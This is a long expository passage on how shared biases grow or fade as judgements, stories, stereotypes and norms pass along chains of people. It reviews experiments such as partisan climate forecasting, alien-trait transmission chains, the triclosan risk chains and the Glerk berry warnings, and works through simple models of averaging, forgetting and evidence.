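Two experiments on American politics suggest this may be fairly common. In the first, reported in *Social Learning and Partisan Bias in the Interpretation of Climate Trends*, Guilbeault, Becker and Centola (2018) showed people a NASA graph of Arctic sea ice and asked them to forecast the amount of ice in 2025. The correct answer was below the last point on the graph. At the first attempt, 74.1 per cent of liberals and 60.6 per cent of conservatives forecast a decline.

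The main experiment had 2,400 participants. Those in networks were in groups of 40, half liberal and half conservative, and each person was linked to four others. After making a first forecast, they had two chances to revise it, each time after seeing the average forecast of those four people. People in control groups revised their forecasts twice without seeing anyone else's. More accurate forecasts earned more money. By the third forecast, 88.3 per cent of conservatives in the mixed networks had the direction right. The share with the right direction rose much less in the control groups, by 3.1 points among conservatives and 4.7 among liberals.

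The researchers also ran five all-conservative networks and five all-liberal networks. In the conservative networks, 71.3 per cent of participants forecast a decline in their final answers, 17 points fewer than among conservatives in mixed networks. They did not do reliably better than the control groups, though five networks are too few to rule out a moderate benefit. The liberal networks beat their controls by 10.2 points. Neither kind of network provided evidence that like-minded people had made each other more biased.

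Some of the mixed networks displayed party logos or told participants the politics of the people whose average they saw. Guilbeault and colleagues conclude that these reminders weakened the learning, but the forecast errors don't clearly show this. Among conservatives, the average error fell by 0.56 or 0.57 million square kilometres in all three kinds of mixed network, compared with 0.33 million in the control groups. The difference from the controls was statistically significant only for the networks without reminders.

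The second experiment, published by Joshua Becker, Ethan Porter and Damon Centola in 2019, focused on like-minded groups and is the closest political counterpart to the dot experiment. According to *Computational Agent-based Models in Opinion Dynamics* (2023), the researchers recruited 560 Republicans and 560 Democrats and divided each party into 16 groups of 35. In 12 of each party's groups, people saw the average estimate of four fellow partisans before each of two revisions. In the other four, they revised alone. The questions were factual ones that the parties tend to answer differently, such as how much unemployment had changed under Barack Obama. Accurate answers again earned more.

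Before running the experiment, the researchers simulated what would happen if the most partisan people were the least willing to revise their estimates. The simulated groups moved away from the truth, much like Navarro and colleagues' populations with a stubborn minority, but the real groups moved towards it. Chuang, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds*, reanalysed the data for eight questions and found that the error of a group's average fell by about 33 per cent of the true value. If the right answer was 100, the group's average ended up about 33 closer to it. This improvement is measured against the groups' own first estimates, so it includes any benefit of simply thinking again. Individual beliefs became 35 per cent more accurate, according to Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, and the two parties' beliefs moved closer together although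 neither saw the other's estimates.

### Why these groups did not amplify their bias

In the dot experiment, like-minded people also saw each other's answers and earned money for being right, yet their bias grew. The form of the answers is probably an important reason. People who see a number tend to move their own estimate part of the way towards it. If a group of Republicans gives an average estimate of 16, and each moves the same fraction of the way towards that average, the group's average stays at 16. Replacing them with new Republicans each round would make no difference, because the newcomers would also start from an average of 16.

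A tally of votes, by contrast, adds to a person's lean instead of drawing the person towards a compromise. But errors can also grow when people give numerical answers. The London students who had to add up coin flips saw each other's numerical estimates, and their errors grew enormously because the task required them to add. Averaging protects a group, and a question about unemployment encourages people to average what they see.

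The partisan experiment also had the same people revise their estimates, so bias entered only through their first estimates. In the dot experiment, each wave consisted of eight new people with the same bias. The comparison above suggests that this difference matters less than the form of the answers, at least if people do average.

Averaging explains why the groups' bias did not grow, but for their estimates to improve, some people must have moved more than others. Suppose the true answer is 10 and three people estimate 12, 16 and 20. Each sees the average of the other two and repeatedly moves their own fraction *f* of the way towards it. They eventually agree on a weighted average of their first estimates, with each person weighted by 1/*f*, so someone whose *f* is half as large counts twice as much.

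| Fraction moved by the people who said 12, 16 and 20 | Final agreement |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 16 |
| 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 | 15 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 | 17 |

Even if everyone starts too high, the group becomes more accurate when its most accurate member is the most stubborn, and less accurate when its least accurate member is. Tian, Wang and Bullo (2022), in *How social influence affects the wisdom of crowds in influence networks*, prove a general version for networks in which everyone has equal standing.

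The same principle gave the strongly biased learners and the independent jurors their influence. The partisan experiment had the opposite outcome to the simulations with a stubborn minority because the more accurate participants in the experiment were also more stubborn. Chuang and colleagues describe this link as the mechanism in human crowds. They measure it by the correlation between the error of a person's first estimate and the size of the revision, adjusting for the person's distance from the neighbours' average because inaccurate people often have further to move.

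Other evidence also suggests that people with unusual estimates are often quite willing to revise them. In a 2017 experiment by Jayles and colleagues, described in *Computational Agent-based Models in Opinion Dynamics*, 360 people estimated quantities such as the number of balls in a jar, saw an average of earlier answers, and could then revise their own. The further that average was from their estimate, the larger the fraction of the distance they moved toward it. People may be less willing to change their minds about political or religious questions, where an unusual view is often a deliberate commitment.

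Equal influence also helps. In both political experiments, everyone in a network had exactly four links, so no single partisan reached the whole group. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) compares such networks with others in which everyone sees the same central person. Exchanging estimates made the average more accurate when links were equal, but with a central person, the result depended on that person's accuracy. Equal links cannot explain the contrast with the dot experiment, however, because all eight votes in a wave counted equally there too.

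None of these experiments changes one feature at a time, so the explanation is partly inferred. A direct test would give the partisan questions to successive waves of new people and show some of them an average and others a tally, such as "6 of 8 said unemployment rose". If the explanation is right, the bias should grow only among those who see the tally. The test would also need to vary payment for accuracy. Becker told Penn Today that his participants' motivation to be accurate was important, and that groups who wanted to stir up controversy might behave differently.

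### Conformity against a shared bias

Stubbornness also matters in a longer-running dispute about why human groups keep different customs. Many researchers have attributed the differences to conformity, which in this literature means copying the majority disproportionately. If 60 per cent of a group does something, a conformist newcomer has a more than 60 per cent chance of doing it too. Small majorities then grow, and two groups that start with different majorities stay different.

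That argument assumes that people have no preference between the customs. In 2020, Morgan and Thompson added a shared cognitive bias to the model and found that the bias usually prevails over conformity. Groups that start with different traditions then drift towards the same one. According to the summary in *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors* (Manning, Thompson and Morgan, 2024), conformity can preserve differences between groups only if there is no bias or if conformity is strong. The case of strong conformity resembles lock-in among dot judges who trust the votes too much.

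Manning and colleagues' own model shows how a weak bias can win when the custom is a matter of degree, such as how much to contribute to a common fund. Newcomers observe some members of the group and combine what they see with a prior that everyone shares. Say they observe ten people and their prior is worth only a tenth of one observation. The group's new average is then

(10 × old average + 0.1 × preferred value)/10.1

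This closes only about 1 per cent of the remaining gap between the tradition and the preferred value in each generation, but nothing reopens the gap, so it halves in about 70 generations. The shared prior acts like the independent jurors because it exerts the same pull at every step, no matter how often people have departed from it.

Manning and colleagues then looked for something that could resist this pull, such as copying successful people. Successful people tend to practise the behaviour that works best in their local environment, so copying them pulls the group towards that behaviour. The group then settles somewhere between that behaviour and the one people are biased towards, regardless of where it started. This can explain why people in the Arctic dress differently from people in the tropics, but it cannot preserve differences unrelated to the environment.

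The other candidate was rewarding people who follow the group's norms or punishing those who don't. Among the Turkana of Kenya, for example, men who fail to join dangerous cattle raids may be beaten by others of their age. When a group reinforces its own norms, people benefit most from doing what the group already does, which favours the existing tradition. In the model, this readily sustained arbitrary differences between groups even when the groups shared a bias. It also meant that a group's earlier customs continued to affect its behaviour after that behaviour had changed.

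## Chains that carry stories, traits and warnings

Stories, warnings and descriptions of colleagues are usually too long for a listener to take in whole, unlike votes or numerical estimates. The listener forgets some of what was said, fills the gaps with whatever seems likely, and passes on the result. The next listener can't tell the original parts from the guesses. If people share the same expectations, their guesses are skewed in the same direction, so a shared bias can build up even when nobody sees a vote tally or tries to agree with anyone.

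### How forgetting turns into bias

Forgetting alone doesn't produce a bias. Derex and colleagues describe a model in which each person in a chain copies the size of a stone hand axe, with errors of up to 3 per cent in either direction, too small to see. Axes from different chains grow apart in size, but their average stays the same because copies are too large as often as too small. The average would move only if people tended to err in the same direction. When participants in an experiment resized pictures of hand axes to match the previous person's, the sizes spread out as the model predicted.

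Suppose a description of a woman passes along a chain of listeners, and half of its details fit a gender stereotype while half contradict it. Each listener remembers half of the details and replaces the others with guesses, 60 per cent of which fit. After one listener, 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 60 = 55 per cent of the details fit. After two, 57.5 per cent fit, and the share levels off at 60 per cent, which is what the listeners would produce if they guessed every detail. A chain of samplers returns to its prior in much the same way.

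The result changes if people remember fitting details slightly better, for example 60 per cent of them and 50 per cent of contradicting ones. A contradicting detail turns into a fitting one with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, and the reverse happens with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. By the rule for two-state chains, the share of fitting details settles at 0.30/0.46, or 65 per cent. It would be only 57 per cent after one person recalled the balanced description.

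People may also drop what they forget without replacing it. If a message starts with equal numbers of fitting and other details, and each link keeps 90 per cent of the fitting ones and 80 per cent of the others, then after ten links 35 per cent of the fitting details and 11 per cent of the others remain. At that point, 76 per cent of the surviving details fit. This share keeps rising towards 100 per cent as the chain gets longer, but by the time it gets close, hardly any of the message is left.

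Derex and colleagues distinguish three stages at which people can favour some kinds of content: when they pay attention to the material, when they recall it, and when they choose what to pass on. All three occur in ordinary conversation, but an experimenter can remove the last by not telling participants that anyone will see their answers. Derex and colleagues also cite an experiment in which material survived better when people learned it once from each of two people than when they learned it twice from the same person.

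Unlike the word lists in *Bartlett revisited*, a story can deteriorate without passing between people, because one person remembering it alone also forgets parts and fills gaps. In *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*, Bergman and Roediger tested people individually on "The War of the Ghosts", a folk tale Bartlett had used, after 15 minutes, a week and six months. The participants forgot parts of the story and distorted it. The clearest check would be to have one person relearn and recall their own last version as many times as the chain has links.

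### Ten conversations about a chemical

In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) had 15 chains of 7 to 12 people discuss triclosan, a common but controversial antibacterial agent. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six media articles from the first page of Google results, then discussed triclosan with the second person for as long as they liked. The second person then discussed it with the third, and so on. The analysis covers at most the first ten people in each chain.

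The researchers identified 61 pieces of information in the conversations, most of which were lost along the chains. In a typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 of them, 13 reached the next position, and only 3 reached the end, all distorted. People in this chain also introduced seven new pieces, two of which survived. The chains also diverged in what they kept. On average, 53 per cent of the information in one chain was missing from another at the first position, and 87 per cent at the tenth. One chain came to focus on Greenpeace protests and another on breastfeeding.

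To measure alarm, two people independently marked each sentence as negative, positive or neutral about triclosan. Both negative and positive statements became rarer, but positive ones disappeared faster. According to curves fitted by Moussaïd and colleagues, about 24 per cent of the original number of negative statements remained at the tenth position, compared with 11 per cent of the positive ones. The ratio of negative to positive statements therefore roughly doubled.

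This is amplification relative to the start of the chain. Nobody retold the articles ten times alone, so the result may only reflect that negative statements are easier for anyone to remember. Participants were also fairly worried at the start, averaging 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the messages may have been moving towards what they already thought. Because the risks of triclosan were uncertain, the experiment can't show whether the growing alarm took people further from the truth.

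Moussaïd and colleagues attribute the change to speakers fitting the message to their own opinions. People who rated triclosan as more dangerous tended to preserve negative statements better relative to positive ones, but the correlation was only 0.25, and they gave these ratings after their conversations. Listeners' opinions in turn moved towards the tone of what they had heard. They moved more when that tone was further from their initial view, with each extra point of distance adding about 0.45 points to the shift.

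That second figure is less reliable than it looks. Participants knew nothing about triclosan beforehand, so their "initial view" was a rating of chemicals in food and cosmetics. The researchers subtracted this rating from both the final opinion and the tone of the message. Random error in that rating would make the two differences correlate even if the conversation had no effect.

The real chains varied too much to study the growth precisely, so the researchers simulated longer ones. Each simulated listener moved partway towards the tone of the message, then added or removed statements according to how worried they were. After 50 links, the message was usually either strongly alarming or strongly reassuring, even if it had started neutral. Chains of like-minded people amplified the message more than mixed ones.

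The rule for changing the message accounts for much of this. People with a worry of 0.6 who hear ten negative and ten positive statements move halfway towards that neutral message, to 0.55. They then add a negative statement with probability 0.55 and remove one with probability 0.45, so negative statements tend to accumulate. This continues after the message has become as negative as they are, because nothing in the rule stops it there. If speakers adjusted a message only until it matched their own view, mild concern would produce a mildly alarming message, and the simulated effect would be much less dramatic.

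### Stereotypes from faulty memory

In conversation, people can persuade each other or say what they think the listener wants to hear. Martin, Hutchison and colleagues (2014), in *The spontaneous formation of stereotypes via cumulative cultural evolution*, ruled this out by running chains whose members didn't know they were in one. They invented 27 aliens, one for each combination of three colours, three shapes and three ways of moving, and gave each alien six personality traits at random from a list of 48.

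There were 24 chains of seven people. The first person in each chain saw 13 of the aliens with their traits, three times each, and then chose six traits from the list for each of the 27 aliens. Most participants didn't notice that some of these aliens were new to them. The answers for 13 randomly chosen aliens became the next person's study material.

| | First person | Seventh person |
| --- | --- | --- |
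| Traits that matched the previous set | 15% | 46% |
| Different traits in use | 39 | 22 |
| Extra similarity between aliens that looked alike, in standard deviations above chance | 2.0 | 5.5 |

The rise from 15 to 46 per cent measures agreement with the previous person. By the seventh person, only 13 per cent of the traits matched the original assignment, about what guessing would achieve. People agreed more because the material had become easier to learn, not because they remembered better. In one chain, blue aliens had become mostly sensible and successful and green ones vulgar, so a participant could often guess an alien's traits correctly from its colour alone.

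The participants expected aliens that looked alike to have similar characters. This shared bias didn't favour any particular stereotype, so chance errors early in a chain could determine which one developed. Attention seems to have mattered too. In 17 of the 24 chains, more traits became attached to colour than to shape or movement, and colour lost this advantage in a later experiment that made it less noticeable.

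By the end, the traits were more organised than in the random seed or in the first person's answers. The first person's answers therefore serve as a baseline for one round of learning, but the experiment had no control in which one person repeatedly relearned their own answers. The traits stopped becoming more organised at about the fourth person, well below the possible maximum, because people kept giving some aliens traits of their own.

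People often notice information that contradicts a real stereotype. *How can you capture cultural dynamics?* describes an experiment in which Yoshihisa Kashima had people pass along a story with some details that fitted gender stereotypes and others that didn't. People retained the surprising details well in the first and second retellings. But stories tend to become more stereotypical as people keep passing them on, so testing one person's memory could miss the bias or even suggest the opposite bias.

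In *Many Mickles Make a Muckle*, Dallimore, Smith and colleagues (2024) adapted the alien experiment to test whether gender stereotypes would return once removed from the seed. Participants learned about 16 office workers from photographs. Each worker had two stereotypically feminine traits, two stereotypically masculine traits and two neutral traits, and the women as a group had the same traits as the men. After seeing each worker three times, participants chose six traits for each from a list of 48. Again, their answers became the next person's study material, and no participant knew about the chain.

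Each chain had four people. Each of the first three rows of the table comes from 16 chains, and each of the last two comes from 32. The percentages are shares of all the traits chosen, and neutral traits make up the rest.

| Workers and team names | Fits the stereotype, person 1 → 4 | Contradicts it, person 1 → 4 | Gap at person 4, in standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women and men, neutral names | 31% → 39% | 36% → 36% | 0.19 |
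| Women and men, feminine-sounding names | 36% → 41% | 34% → 29% | 0.87 |
| Women and men, masculine-sounding names | 36% → 44% | 32% → 27% | 1.09 |
| The same, with new faces | 35% → 41% | 33% → 28% | 0.84 |
| Only women or only men, masculine-sounding names | 33% → 36% | 34% → 37% | 0.04 |

With neutral team names, traits that fit the stereotype increased but didn't end up reliably more common than those that contradicted it. The stereotype returned more clearly with names such as "community outreach team" or "mobility analyst team". It did not return when all the workers were the same sex, presumably because gender then didn't help tell them apart. A shared stereotype therefore affects a chain only if the situation brings it to mind.

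The first person showed no detectable bias in any of the experiments. Across the three experiments with neutral, feminine and masculine names, fitting and contradicting traits each made up 34 per cent of the first person's choices, with a margin of error of about four percentage points on the difference. By the fourth person, fitting traits made up 41 per cent and contradicting traits 31 per cent. A small bias may have been present from the start, but the data are also compatible with none.

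Dallimore and colleagues also examined the errors, in which people invented traits. Errors that fitted the stereotype stayed at 26 per cent of all choices, while errors that contradicted it fell from 27 to 18 per cent. Correct choices, meaning only those that matched the previous person's, increased for both kinds of trait, but more for traits that fitted the stereotype.

People later in the chain seem to have added more bias than earlier people. The first person raised the share of fitting traits by 0.7 percentage points over what they had studied, and the fourth raised it by 4.5. In the simple model of forgetting and guessing above, each person instead adds less than the one before. Perhaps people who notice that the women in their material are mostly caring start to guess "caring" whenever they forget a woman's trait. The researchers looked for this pattern only after reviewers raised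 the question, and the difference is modest (0.35 standard deviations), so it needs a separate test.

The seed treated women and men alike, so the final stereotype was both more biased than the seed and further from the truth. It was also more biased than the first person's answers, which serve as a baseline for one person learning balanced material. As in the alien experiment, nobody relearned their own answers, so the experiment doesn't show that the stereotype needed four different people's memories to return.

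### Percentages for two imaginary villages

People have less room to invent when they pass on numbers. Woźniak, Charbonneau and Knoblich (2026), in *Biases in cultural transmission of information about a minimal ingroup*, ran 18 chains of ten people. They told each participant that they belonged to one of two villages, Green or Blue, and that strangers lived in the other. Psychologists call an arbitrary grouping like this a minimal group, and people still tend to favour their own.

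Participants read what percentage of each village had a given trait, such as being friendly, lazy or busy, for 21 traits. After each trait, they marked the two villages' percentages from memory on a line labelled only at its ends, with 0 and 100. The next person received these marks as numbers. Unlike participants in the stereotype experiments, these participants knew that someone from either village might receive their answers, so they had a reason to present their own village well. The starting percentages averaged 50 for positive, neutral and negative traits alike.

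Over ten generations, all three averages fell to about 35. Much of this drift evidently came from how people mark numbers on the line, rather than from anything about villages. In a control experiment, 30 people marked random numbers on the same line. They were accurate above 50 but placed smaller numbers too low, by as much as 6.5 points for numbers between 30 and 40. An error of a few points that most people share can thus add up to 15 points over ten generations.

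The evidence for favouritism is more mixed. Participants gave their own village higher percentages for positive and neutral traits, by about a third of a standard deviation each. They gave it slightly lower percentages for negative traits, but that difference could be due to chance. The planned analysis, which treated the generations as separate categories, showed no sign that the gap between the villages widened along the chain. In a model that treated generation as a continuous scale, percentages declined more slowly for people's own village on positive and neutral traits, but not on negative ones.

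Simple favouritism doesn't explain why neutral traits behaved like positive ones. Woźniak and colleagues suggest that people remembered their own village more accurately and also wanted to present it well. For negative traits these tendencies would work against each other, since accurate memory slows their decline and favouritism speeds it up. The researchers acknowledge that this explanation is speculative.

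The chains also did not return to people's prior beliefs. A separate group of 51 people estimated how common each trait is in the general population, and their estimates did not correlate reliably with the final percentages (0.16). For example, they estimated that 64 per cent of the population was friendly, but the chains ended at 35 per cent. The error in marking the line may have hidden any pull towards prior beliefs. Participants had also just read the exact numbers, so they had little need to rely on those beliefs.

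The final percentages were further from 50 than the seed was. They were also further from the truth, because the seed defined the truth about these villages. The control experiment provides a baseline for one person marking a number once. It separates the effect of the line from the effect of the villages, but not the effect of transmission from the effect of repetition. Someone who kept copying their own marks would probably drift downwards as well.

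### From unsafe to forbidden

Shortening a message can also change its meaning. In *Norms emerge through iterated learning* (Partington, Kamtekar and Nichols, 2025), participants read about an imaginary island where "purple berries are poisonous to Glerks", a kind of yellow creature. They wrote what they would tell their child if they were a Glerk parent, then rated statements about the berries from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Each person in the next generation read one of these summaries instead of the original, and so on for four generations. Other versions of the story warned about freezing rivers, weak branches, snakes and tigers. Each version had about 90 people per generation.

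Parents increasingly wrote "Don't eat the purple berries" without giving the reason. Readers couldn't tell whether eating the berries was dangerous or against the rules, and many assumed there was a rule. Another group, Generation 0, read the original text and rated the statements without writing a summary.

| | Generation 0 | Generation 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "It is forbidden" | 3.48 | 4.32 |
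| "Glerks are punished for it" | 3.21 | 3.82 |

The midpoint of the scale is 3.5, so the average participant went from slight disagreement to agreement. Ratings of how unsafe the action was fell slightly but remained high.

Generation 0 is a proper solo baseline for people who read the original. Later readers were more inclined than Generation 0 to see a rule, which went beyond what the original stated. But Generation 0 also had better information, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of a shorter message from readers' tendency to infer rules. There was no control in which one person repeatedly summarised their own summary, and that process might also have lost the reason.

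The researchers' second study helps separate these effects. It began with the statement that Glerks don't like purple berries because they find them "icky". People who received only a command rated eating the berries 1.25 points more forbidden than people who also received a reason. The average rises because more readers receive bare commands, so each reader's tendency to infer a rule need not grow from one generation to the next. The rise must stop once nearly everyone receives a bare command. Some readers also explained the command by assuming the berries were dangerous, and ratings of the berries as unsafe rose from 2.68 to 4.62.

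The next study found that the process could produce a rule for a group that didn't need it. The berries were now poisonous only to Hibbles, a blue creature, but the parents were still Glerks. The share of summaries that gave Glerks a bare command not to eat the berries rose from 9 per cent in the first generation to 44 per cent in the fourth. This is the clearest case of a message moving away from the truth, though the new rule was not very firm. The average rating for "forbidden" started at 1.39 and rose by about 0.63 per generation, which would put it near 3.3 by the fourth generation, still below the midpoint.

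Another study started with the rule that Glerks "are not allowed" to eat purple berries. The rule mostly survived, but the share of bare commands fell from 91 to 63 per cent, and more people wrote that the berries were unsafe. Agreement that eating them was forbidden fell slightly, to 4.93, whereas it had risen in chains that started from a danger. The two kinds of chain may have been approaching the same mixture of commands and reasons, but four generations are too few to tell.

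The last study replaced the child with an adult who had just moved to the island. Readers again became more likely to see a prohibition, but their ratings of whether the berries were "allowed" or "permitted" didn't change reliably. The effect may therefore be weaker between peers.

All the participants were English-speaking adults in the United States, and each heard from one stranger they couldn't question. Partington and colleagues note that disagreement among speakers, or doubts about a speaker's authority, might stop a rule from forming. The researchers also removed any summary that didn't mention the action (about 8 per cent in the first study), so although a warning could turn into a rule, it couldn't be forgotten altogether.

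## Fresh evidence, feedback and the decay of planted errors

Suppose an experimenter fakes the first tally in a dot experiment, so that eight people read "8 of 8 chose blue" although nobody has voted yet. The fake tally sways these eight people, and their real votes sway the next eight, but each group passes on only part of the influence it received. The effect soon disappears because nobody repeats the deception, whereas a bias that everyone shares persists because each new group brings it again.

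With the dot experiment's values, each wave passes on a fraction α*n*/4, or about 0.46, of the previous wave's lean. A planted error therefore shrinks to 46 per cent of its original size after one wave, 22 per cent after two and about 2 per cent after five. The table uses the full formula to show the share of people who would choose blue after the fake tally when the display favours neither colour. In the last two columns, everyone has a bias of 0.268, as the solo judges with a bonus did.

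| Wave after the fake tally | Nobody is biased | Everyone is biased towards blue | Everyone is biased towards green |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 71.7% | 76.8% | 65.9% |
| 2 | 59.9% | 68.2% | 50.7% |
| 3 | 54.6% | 64.7% | 43.7% |
| 4 | 52.1% | 63.2% | 40.5% |
| 5 | 51.0% | 62.6% | 39.1% |
| Long run | 50% | 62.0% | 38.0% |

By the fifth wave, each group is within about a point of where it would have settled without the fake. If people trusted the votes enough to pass the lock-in threshold, the fake could instead create a self-sustaining majority.

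### A light that seemed to move

People who look at a still point of light in a dark room see it drift by a few centimetres. In 1936 Muzafer Sherif had confederates pose as participants and greatly exaggerate this movement aloud. Most of the real participants then gave similar estimates. Jacobs and Campbell (1961) tested how long such a norm would outlast the people who planted it. As Mesoudi and Whiten describe the experiment, a newcomer replaced one member of the group after each round of estimates. The exaggeration remained detectable for about four or five generations after the last confederate had left. Estimates then tended to return to those of groups that had never included a confederate.

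If the exaggeration became undetectable when about 5 per cent of it was left, each generation kept roughly half. That is close to the figure for the dot experiment, but the comparison is loose because each wave in the dot experiment replaces everyone at once. In the study with confederates, only one person changed per generation, so some of those who remained had heard the confederates themselves.

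The light never moved, so the groups that recovered from the planted exaggeration were still wrong. Every newcomer saw the light drift a little, which renewed the ordinary illusion, but after the confederates left, nobody arrived believing that it drifted far. Jacobs and Campbell concluded that social influence alone could not sustain an arbitrary tradition when newcomers kept departing from it in the same direction, and that lasting beliefs must have some value of their own. The illusion suggests that a belief may also last because people are prone to it.

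Later experiments made conventions last longer. Zucker (1977) repeated the experiment with instructions that emphasised membership of an organisation, and newcomers adopted the exaggerated norm more faithfully. This would correspond to a larger social weight in the dot formula. If each wave passed on 90 per cent of a planted error instead of 46, 59 per cent of it would remain after five waves.

Advice can also stabilise a convention. Schotter and Sopher (2003) had successive pairs play a game in which both players earned money only if they chose the same option, but each player would earn more from a different option. Mesoudi and Whiten report that when pairs advised their successors what to choose and why, conventions lasted for long periods, separated by brief bursts of change. When pairs saw only the record of earlier choices and earnings, behaviour kept fluctuating. However, players in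 this game earn money by agreeing, so a convention is useful to them in a way that an exaggerated estimate of a light's movement is not.

### Accurate judgements fade too

A planted judgement can fade even if it is correct and people can see that it is. Moussaïd, Herzog and colleagues (2017), in *Reach and speed of judgment propagation in the laboratory*, ran 20 chains of six people who judged the main direction of a cloud of moving dots. The first person in each chain had an easy version of the task and the others a hard one. Everyone made an estimate, saw the final estimate of the person before them, and could then revise their own. The correct direction appeared after each of the 15 rounds, so people could learn how accurate their predecessor was.

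The first person's accuracy spread to the second person after two rounds, to the third after four and to the fourth after about eight. It rarely reached the fifth or sixth. This seems to be because people copied imprecisely and, in the model that best fitted their behaviour, counted their predecessor's errors twice as heavily as their own. In simulations, the first person's influence travelled about ten links with imprecise copying alone, but only three or four with both habits. Running the simulations for 100 rounds hardly extended its reach, because each further link took almost three times as long to reach as the one before.

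### Why another look does not remove a shared bias

Participants in each wave of the dot experiment looked at the dots themselves, but this fresh evidence doesn't remove a bias they all share. New looks help with errors that differ from person to person. If one person happens to notice a cluster of blue dots and another a cluster of green, their errors tend to cancel out. A shared bias affects every look in the same direction, so each new look adds more bias along with more evidence.

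The chain then multiplies the sum of the evidence and the bias. Suppose the dots add 0.4 in log-odds towards blue while everyone has a bias of 0.27 towards green. Solo judges lean towards blue by about 3 percentage points, and a chain with the fitted α increases this to about 6. If the dots add only 0.2, solo judges lean towards green by a little under 2 points, and the chain increases this to a little over 3. More waves strengthen whichever answer the solo judges already favour. That answer changes only if the evidence becomes stronger relative to the bias, for example because people get a longer look or a clearer display.

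### Evidence that enters the inference

Griffiths and Kalish's samplers settle at their prior however the world is arranged. Perfors and Navarro (2011), in *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world*, trace this to the assumption that a language has no bearing on what learners expect to come across. If a language with separate words for small and large things instead leads learners to expect things to come in two distinct sizes, a learner who sees such a world has a reason to favour that language before hearing a single word.

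Write *x* for the set of things a learner sees, Q(*x*) for how often the world presents that set, and P(*h*|*x*) for the probability the learner gives to language *h* after seeing the things but hearing nobody speak. Perfors and Navarro show that the long-run share of *h* is approximately

Σ Q(*x*) · P(*h*|*x*)

where the sum runs over all possible sets. This is the average belief of learners who have looked at the world and have not yet listened to anyone. The approximation requires each learner to see a fairly representative sample of the world.

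For example, suppose the prior favours language A by 3 to 2, and the evidence each learner sees favours language B by 4 to 1. The odds on A become 3 to 8, so A settles at 27 per cent instead of 60. The evidence counts only once, although every generation sees it. A chain of a hundred such learners is no better informed about the world than one newcomer who has seen the evidence, because each generation's influence fades in the same way as a seed's.

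To test the idea, Perfors and Navarro had people learn made-up words for 36 squares that differed in size and brightness. In one condition the sizes clustered into small and large, in another the brightness levels clustered into dark and light, and in a control condition both varied evenly. Each condition had two chains of 20 people. The first person in each chain learned a random word for each square, and each later person learned the words the previous person had produced.

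The researchers scored how closely the final words divided the squares by size or by brightness, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the level expected by chance. When the sizes were clustered, the average score was 0.70 for size and 0.08 for brightness. When brightness was clustered, it was 0.07 for size and 0.70 for brightness. The control languages matched neither division. Each condition had only two chains, but the people came from the same population and differed only in the squares they saw, so the difference in scores is hard to attribute to their prior.

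Evidence can also accumulate over generations if newcomers use a belief's popularity in place of their own prior. Hardy, Krafft and colleagues (2022), in *Overcoming Individual Limitations Through Distributed Computation*, describe a simple way to do this, which they call social sampling. A newcomer picks someone from the previous generation at random and compares that person's belief with a new piece of evidence. The better the belief fits the evidence, the more likely the newcomer is to adopt it. If the newcomer doesn't adopt it, they pick another person and try again. In an infinitely large population, the share of people who hold a belief then equals the probability Bayes' rule would give it from all the evidence anyone has ever seen.

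Such a population recovers quickly from a planted error. If 90 per cent of people start out wrong and each generation's evidence favours the truth by 2 to 1, the share who are right rises from 10 per cent to 18, 31, 47 and 64 per cent over the first four generations, and reaches 93 per cent in the seventh. Hardy and colleagues had 600 people classify imaginary gemstones using four new test results and the previous group's judgements, and found that the model approximated much of the data well.

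However, the model assumes unbiased judgements. Evidence eventually outweighs an initial bias, which counts only once, but a bias in how everyone reads the evidence would count again in each generation. Suppose the evidence favours the truth by 2 to 1, but people's bias shifts their reading of it by a factor of 3 towards the wrong answer. The odds on the truth then fall by a third every generation, and the population becomes certain of the wrong answer.

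### Feedback that runs into the same bias

Feedback on results seems a more reliable cure, because a score doesn't depend on what anyone expects. *Human biases limit cumulative innovation* (Thompson and Griffiths, 2021) tested this with virtual arrowheads. Participants adjusted an arrowhead's width and length to catch as much food as possible on a virtual hunt. Each person briefly saw the previous person's arrowhead, rebuilt it from memory, and then tried out variations on four scored practice hunts. There was one best design, and any step towards it raised the score.

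The experiment measured the bias separately by having 250 people, in 25 chains of ten, rebuild arrowheads without receiving scores. Their average design was somewhat wider and longer than the middle of the available range. Another 1,000 people, also in chains of ten, received scores in one of four environments that differed only in which design was best.

| Distance from the intuitive design to the best one, in width | In length | Average score |
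| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 pixels | 8 pixels | 950 |
| 28 pixels | 8 pixels | 934 |
| 12 pixels | 33 pixels | 883 |
| 28 pixels | 33 pixels | 856 |

People did worse when the best design was further from the one they found intuitive, although the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. By the end of the third generation, the starting design had lost its influence, but the bias remained. Neither the scores nor the designs showed any further trend over the next seven generations.

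The model behind the experiment explains why. In each generation, imperfect memory moves the design a fraction λ of the way towards the intuitive one, and practice moves it a fraction *g* of the way towards the best one. The chain stops moving, on average, when the two pulls balance, which happens at

intuitive design + *g*/(*g* + λ) × (best design − intuitive design)

In Thompson and Griffiths' regressions, the chains were about a third of the way from the intuitive design to the best one, so the bias pulled about twice as strongly as the scores. More practice would raise *g*, and more accurate copying would lower λ, but more generations would change neither. If people copied the previous arrowhead exactly, λ would be zero and the chain would reach the best design.

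### Copying people who did well

Newcomers can also use feedback indirectly, by copying whoever got good results. Imagine that they copy someone with the right answer twice as often as someone with the wrong one. A shared bias then makes one in five of those who copied the right answer slip into the wrong one, and nobody slips the other way. If a share *q* of one generation is right, the share in the next generation is

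0.8 × 2*q*/(1 + *q*)

The share of people with the right answer settles at 60 per cent. If they attracted only 1.25 times as many copiers as people with the wrong answer, their advantage would not make up for the slips and the right answer would die out. Even if everyone copied someone who was right, a fifth would still slip, so at most 80 per cent could be right. Selection by success removes errors from earlier generations, but it cannot yet remove the latest ones, because newcomers make them after choosing whom to copy.

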